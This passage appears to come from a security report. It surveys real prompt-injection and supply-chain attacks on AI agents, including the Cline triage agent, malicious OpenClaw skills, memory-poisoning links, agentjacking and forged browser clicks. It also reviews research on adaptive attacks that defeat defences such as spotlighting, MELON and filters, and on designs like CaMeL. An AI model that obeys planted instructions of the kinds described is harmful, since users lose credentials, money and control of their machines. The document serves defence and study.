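In the third case, the attacker did get in through an agent. Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, used Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone could open an issue and the sorting agent could run commands. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published new releases. An attacker who got the agent to run malicious code could alter the cached files, wait for the publishing workflow to load them, and steal the publishing keys.

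The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour. It also tried to cancel the exposed npm key but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the key to publish a version of Cline that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

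The attacker didn't learn the method from Khan's article. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from 28 January, twelve days before the article appeared. The issue's title contained text copied from a public repository where Khan had been testing the flaw. The same account had attacked a New Relic test repository that invited such attempts, so Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

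Cline describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and nothing else in the package had changed. Bargury objects that the incident could not have been more serious. Cline is judging the harm done, which was small, while Bargury is judging the attacker's access, which was enough to run any program on the computer of anyone who installed the update.

The three agents in Bargury's title never exchanged messages. The attacker misled only the agent that sorted issues. The other two were Cline, the product that carried the unwanted software, and OpenClaw, the software itself.

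### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw users can add skills (packages of written instructions for the agent) from a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords from Macs.

ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically, but Unit 42 found five malicious ones that were still available between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another gave financial advice using a list of about 60 products, with links that earned its publisher a commission. The skill downloaded this list from the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations without updating the skill.

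A third skill, letssendit, instructed many people's agents to pay cryptocurrency into the publisher's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher could buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell when the agents' activity had attracted outside buyers. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents took part or how much anyone lost. This is the clearest case in the record of an attacker using several agents at once. The agents acted together because they had all loaded the same instructions, so none of them had to mislead another.

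Ordinary businesses have also poisoned the memory of AI assistants as outsiders, using only a link that the user clicks. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a Microsoft study of "Summarize with AI" links on company websites. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, in which clicking the link also saved a note in the user's AI assistant to treat the company as a trusted source.

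| | Starting access | Access gained | What the agents did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Q** | Proposing a code change, by the attacker's account | Changing the official extension | Nothing, because the code failed | None |
| **Nx** | Opening a pull request | Running code on users' computers | One or more agents per victim searched for secrets | Thousands of secrets and private repositories exposed |
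| **Cline** | Opening an issue | Running code on users' computers | One agent ran the attacker's code | Unwanted software installed |
| **Password-stealing skills** | Publishing an add-on | Running code on users' computers | Each agent passed on or followed false setup steps | Number of victims unknown |
| **letssendit** | Publishing an add-on | Spending the agents' cryptocurrency | Many agents paid into one wallet | Amount unknown |
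| **Summary links** | Putting a link on a website | Writing to an assistant's memory | Each assistant saved a note | Possibly biased advice |

None of these attackers needed a model's weights, and none rewrote messages between agents, controlled a minority of the agents reporting to a manager, or disturbed a sensor. The attack closest to action replacement was postmark-mcp, which secretly copied emails.

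### Two demonstrations from 2026

Researchers have shown other ways to gain access that don't appear among the malicious cases. In June, the security company Tenet described "agentjacking", which exploits Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that an attacker can use this key to submit a false report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent reads the report and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

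Tenet reported an 85% success rate in tests on more than 100 real targets, using popular agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It isn't clear whether the 85% is a share of attempts or of targets. The attack worked even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys, but an organisation is at risk only if its developers connect an agent to Sentry and let the agent run commands. The attacker's access is much like that in the Cline case, where an outsider could also write to a list of problems that an agent was supposed to handle.

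The attack that Manifold Security published in July needs a different kind of access, a malicious extension in the user's browser. Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant didn't check whether a click was real, so another extension could forge one and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, it did this silently.

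The forged click starts a task that the model's developer designed, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. A better-trained model would be just as exposed, but checking the origin of each click could stop the attack. The attacker is limited to the nine tasks, though, and must first get the user to install the extension.

### Prompt injection in the field

Individual cases don't show how often attackers try. Some researchers have searched the public web for planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. A few templates accounted for most of the injections.

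Not all of these are attacks, because some of the people who plant instructions are site owners who may only want to influence or deter AI tools that visit their pages. Google ran a similar search. It looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek. Google found that many of the apparent injections were examples in articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and a smaller number of malicious instructions.

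Google's detections of malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by daily.dev (2026). However, Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that it saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers weren't yet using published research at scale. Google's search left out social media, where anyone can post text for an agent to find.

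Some of the planted text has an obvious criminal purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page with instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, aimed at agents that can make payments. The page shows that someone tried to steal money, but not whether any agent paid.

Check Point's data is closer to a record of attacks in progress, because its software examines prompts on their way to AI systems. The rate at which the software classified long prompts as malicious rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what Check Point observed, while the rate for short prompts stayed about the same. Check Point takes this as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, since long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool results.

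Even when a filter flags few prompts, most of its detections can be false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million prompts are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It makes 900 correct detections and 9,990 false ones. The filter flags about 1.1% of all prompts, but only about 8% of those are real attacks. A constant false-alarm rate wouldn't explain a fivefold rise, but that rate could change if customers began sending different kinds of documents or Check Point changed its filter.

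Even a correct detection doesn't show that an attack succeeded. For an attack to succeed, the agent must read the text, obey it and have the permissions to carry it out. If the filter blocks the prompt, the agent never reads it. Successful attacks are more likely to be among the prompts the filter missed, which the detection rate doesn't count. A rise in detections can therefore mean more attacks, a better filter or both, and it doesn't directly measure harm.

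### What researchers study

The mix of vulnerabilities in published research differs from the mix in recorded attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* classified 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 by the main vulnerability they examined. About 66% concerned an agent's inputs, including prompt injection and jailbreaking, while four papers (4.7%) concerned its actions, such as misusing tools or escaping from a sandbox. There were 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. The review also scored the papers from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and they averaged 4.1 for a clear threat model but 2.9 for applicability to the real world.

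The review says this balance doesn't match the real risk. The recorded attacks partly support that, since those on Amazon Q, Nx and Cline all depended on excessive permissions and were designed to run commands. But the count exaggerates the mismatch because the review gave each paper only one main category. The Cline attack started with a prompt injection and ended with stolen publishing keys, so a paper about it could have gone in either group. The review also excluded agents trained by reinforcement learning, so its figures don't measure how much effort goes into replaced actions or adversarial policies.

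In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues had argued more broadly, from three case studies, that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics and that threat models should take the attacker's costs into account. The gradients in the title show which small changes to an input would most affect a model's output, and calculating them exactly requires the model's weights. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that the attacks researchers study could all occur in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available.

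The attacks on agents fit this argument. The Cline attacker copied someone else's text, and the Nx attacker tried three wordings of the request to the agents. One wording, which described the work as penetration testing (an authorised test of security), led to more refusals. Neither attacker needed a method like ReMA's or MAST's, because the surrounding software gave them so much access once a simple trick had worked.

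The more demanding research still matters because attackers, who use simple methods while those work, may turn to harder ones if companies fix the permissions. They can also adopt research quickly, as the Cline attacker did by watching Khan's test repository. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that by July 2026, criminals on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that some were available by subscription, so a buyer might not need to understand the research.

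### What the record leaves out

Much of this evidence comes from Check Point, Koi, Wiz, Unit 42, Tenet and Manifold, which all sell security products or services and so have a reason to publicise the threats these address. Check Point, for example, says that prompt injection has moved into "routine use", but the count it cites, by Khodayari and Acharya, includes instructions from ordinary site owners. Companies that were attacked have a reason to play down the damage. Details that a company would rather not publish, such as Cline's admission that it deleted the wrong key, are more convincing than the company's overall verdict.

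Victims may not report an attack, or may not know it happened. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. Wiz could identify them only because the attacker had published the stolen data on GitHub. If the attacker had sent the data to a private server, the number of known victims would probably be much smaller.

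Attacks on public software are also more likely to be recorded. Bargury could recover the deleted Cline issue because an archive records GitHub activity, and anyone can download and examine a malicious skill. An intruder who rewrote messages between two agents inside a company would leave no such evidence. The company might find a wrong payment and blame the model, especially if its logs contained only the altered message.

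Check Point reports that a compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different AI providers, exposed the login credentials it was handling. The known damage was the exposure of these credentials, which a thief could use immediately. Someone with the same access could also have changed what agents using the gateway read, and an outside researcher would have had little chance of finding out.

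## How the assumed attacker changes the verdict on a defence

The recorded attackers mostly used simple methods, and researchers have often tested defences against simple methods too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

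Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaking. Every attack repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring how well they work on the defended system, and revising the best. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's weights to calculate which words to change. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they worked. The third, the search method, had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts. The fourth relied on more than 500 people who entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

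Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but the search method raised them above 95%. The rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on example attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. The search also got past filters that screen text for injections, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard.

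MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, planted text probably caused them. The search already succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. With information about how MELON worked, it could produce text that behaved differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

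These rates are for a determined attacker, who has plenty of computing power and can try again after each failure. Against the filters, the attacker could also see how suspicious each text looked. A rate of 95% means the search eventually found a working text for 95% of the tasks, not that 95% of its texts worked. On some of the tasks, the search was compared with human competitors. It succeeded in 69% of cases, and they succeeded in all of them, counting a case as a success if any one competitor solved it.

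Adapting an attack no longer takes much expertise. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code could read the code of three defences and write attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. In *David vs. Goliath* (Kachman, 2026), an attacking agent with no tools tries to persuade another agent to misuse the tools it has. On the hardest tasks, a baseline attacker succeeded 1.7% of the time and a trained one 67.0% of the time against the same target.

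More access can help an attacker defeat a defence, just as more effort can. MIRROR, for example, stopped every attacker who controlled two of five message routes but none who controlled three. SecMAS became vulnerable when a group contained more malicious agents than the company had allowed for.

### Six attacks on the same systems

*TAMAS* varies the attacker's access while keeping the systems the same. It has five teams of four agents, which work on news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Each team is tested on ten examples of each of six attacks. Two of the attacks change the user's request, one changes what an agent reads while working, and three change the standing instructions of one or more agents. Four of the six also give the agents a malicious tool.

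The table shows how often each attack succeeded in AutoGen, averaged over ten models:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | With a manager | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct injection** | Adds a command to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| **Impersonation** | Adds a false claim of authority to the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| **Indirect injection** | Adds a command to what an agent reads | 27% | 56% | 52% |
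| **Byzantine agent** | Makes one agent give wrong or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| **Contradicting agents** | Makes two similar agents disagree | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| **Colluding agents** | Makes agents pursue a harmful goal together | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Whether a manager makes a team safer depends on the attacker. Compared with fixed turns, a manager halved the success rate of indirect injection but made almost no difference to direct injection. A company worried about malicious web pages rather than its own users would therefore have a reason to prefer a manager.

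An attacker who controls an agent can make it send any text, so this attacker can't in general be weaker than one who only writes text. The table seems to show the reverse, but the low rates for attackers who control agents partly reflect how *TAMAS* counts success. Direct injection succeeds if an agent calls the malicious tool, but collusion succeeds only if all the colluding agents do their part, and in several runs just one of them did.

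The attacks also followed fixed scripts. ReMA, which instead tests its malicious answers on a copy of the manager, succeeded every time in some settings with two malicious agents out of ten. The 4% for collusion is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with two agents could achieve. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old.

### Four defences on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested defences separately and together on their six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tried 50 malicious texts on each of 14 attack routes. Three routes went through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents and three through the manager's coordination of the work.

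The first defence signs each message and attaches a record of who contributed to it. The second, sanitising, checks the format and length of each agent's inputs and outputs and uses a classifier to look for commands. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires. The fourth monitors traffic between agents for anomalies, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages | Coordination |
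|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warnings in prompts only** | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| **Signing** | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| **Sanitising** | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| **Limited tools** | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| **Anomaly detection** | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| **All four** | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

How effective each defence appears depends on the attacker's route. Signing stopped nearly all attacks through messages but none through tool results. Limiting tools stopped agents from calling any outside their roles, but injections that misused permitted tools still worked.

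Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The figures in the bottom row average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, which doesn't match the reported 4.2%, but the reduction is large either way.

Paul and Nandy adapted their attacks only to the undefended system. They revised texts that failed against the agents' original prompts, then kept the same 50 texts per route when they added the defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapted to the defences might do better. The classifier is the most obvious target, since Nasr and colleagues got past similar filters by rewording, though rewording wouldn't give an agent access to a tool it doesn't have.

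Whether signing works also depends on how the false message arises, because an honest agent that repeats planted text will still sign its message. *SMSR* (2026) measured a similar difference for entries in an agent's memory. Requiring signatures reduced the success rate of attacks using unsigned entries to 0%. Attackers who could write validly signed entries succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, and adding a second defence lowered this to 37.8% for a single malicious entry.

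It is hard to know how well the combined result would carry over to another company's agents. Paul and Nandy tested one system, using three models from 2024. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), rewriting agents' role descriptions to resist attacks protected some models but not others. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a rule-based check that made no useful difference on two sets of AgentDojo tasks outside its coverage. On one set, attacks succeeded 8.81% of the time with the check and 7.86% without it. In *PIArena* (2026), Geng, Yin and colleagues note that many defences first reported as effective later proved weak on more varied data and attacks.

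### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

Developers often collect prompt injections that work on a model and then train the model to resist them. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm found that training on the larger of two collections produced the weaker defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

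The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 (27.5%). A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

According to the researchers, this happens because an attack tool tends to reuse a trick once it works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. A model trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks learns to resist those tricks but may remain vulnerable to others.

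The comparison was between two trained copies of the model, and the researchers had chosen the 40 test tasks because simple attacks already worked on them with the untrained model, so the result doesn't mean that training made the model easier to hijack. The collections of examples came from different tools and differed in more than size, so the result also doesn't mean that extra examples are harmful in themselves.

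*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites more direct evidence that training on additional attacks can weaken a defence. In one study it cites, adding automatically generated attacks that mostly followed two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also cites a case from Anthropic in which the attack missing from training relied on a different kind of access. Training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text the user had pasted.

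Testing has the same problem as training, since even an adaptive attacker may overlook a weakness. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. They recommend reporting how many techniques work against a model as well as how often attacks succeed.

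The November researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the trained agent less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Another remedy is to keep training the attacker as the model improves. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns through self-play. The attacker also needed variety, because it settled on a narrow set of strategies when it trained against only one defender.

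### Designs that limit what an injection can do

A different approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what they can cause. Giving agents narrow permissions and separate identities does this, as does CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL combines a fixed plan with checks on data.

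Suppose a clerk asks the purchasing system to pay this week's invoices. CaMeL's planning model writes a program for this task before any model reads an email. A second model, which has no tools, then extracts the amounts and account numbers. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against the company's rules for that tool.

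An invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can supply a false account number for the transfer. The labels let the software reject that number if the company has written a rule about where account numbers may come from.

*The Same Zero* points out that two defences can both have an attack success rate of 0% and offer different guarantees. In the tests of multi-CaMeL, attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any defence, or against GPT-4.1 with multi-CaMeL. A better-written text might change the GPT-5.5 result, because it depends on how the model responded to the particular texts tested. Better wording would make little difference to the GPT-4.1 result, which depends largely on software.

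This protection can make agents much less useful. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 and a fixed attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| **Spotlighting** | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| **Injection detector** | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| **CaMeL** | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| **KAIROS** | 2.7% | 85.1% |

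CaMeL let through one attack in 629 but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's original tests. The rate may be lower here partly because nobody was available to approve actions that CaMeL had blocked. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Hempel and colleagues left it out of a second benchmark, in which agents must change their plans as they learn more, because CaMeL fixes its program at the start.

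The paper's own defence, KAIROS, lets the agent plan freely but controls what leaves its virtual machine. It allows actions whose data comes from trusted sources and holds back doubtful ones while the agent continues working on a copy of its files. Another language model, or a person, decides whether to release the held actions. When KAIROS instead refused every doubtful action, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, so much of the defence's usefulness depends on that second judgement.

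An attacker can also try to mislead the judge. In a test on a different model, an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time with KAIROS and 52.4% without it. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. Hempel and colleagues call 8.8% a lower bound because this attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked.

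CaMeL covers only some kinds of access. It trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who gets a clerk to paste malicious text into that request. It also trusts the output of some tools, so a supplier of one of those tools could return false data with a trusted label. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security company SentinelAI, add that CaMeL doesn't check what people read. An agent might include a planted instruction in a summary, and an employee might follow it.

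A program can also leak information without breaking a rule. For example, if it requests a web page n times, where n is a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn n by counting the requests.

CaMeL checks only the tool calls that go through its own software. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials, as in the AgentCore attack, can call the cloud services directly. An attacker in the gateway to the bank can change a transfer after CaMeL has approved it. A company with hundreds of tools also has to write and maintain rules for all of them, and if it forgets one, a false value could get through even though the plan is safe.

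### The case for filters

Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Real attackers also face disadvantages that the tests leave out. Damianakis and Psounis point out that real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each failed attempt might get them caught.

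Simple written rules can be enough against casual attackers. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and a few lines of instructions told it not to reveal credentials or run commands from emails. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

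If the 6,000 attempts had been independent, zero successes would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%. But 10.7% of the attacks in *LivePI* succeeded against the same model, where the attackers had different goals and more ways to reach the agent. Irrarázaval's attackers normally got no reply, so they couldn't learn from their failures. After about 500 emails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise.

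A filter's value depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose an email has a 20% chance of misleading the purchasing system, and a filter reduces this to 2%. The chance of at least one success in five independent attempts falls from 67% to 10%. Over 100 attempts, the chance with the filter is 87%, but each attempt gives the company an opportunity to notice the attacker. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the filter avoids being noticed during those attempts and sends the company only the email that worked.

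Filters can also keep an agent from completing harmless tasks. In Hempel and colleagues' test, the agent completed about as few harmless tasks with the injection detector as with CaMeL, even though the detector let through far more attacks. A company should therefore measure how much ordinary work a filter blocks before relying on it.

The purchasing company could filter incoming email and have the transfer tool reject any account number that isn't in the company's supplier records. The filter would leave employees fewer suspicious payments to investigate, and the account check would stop any email that got past the filter from redirecting the money to a new account.
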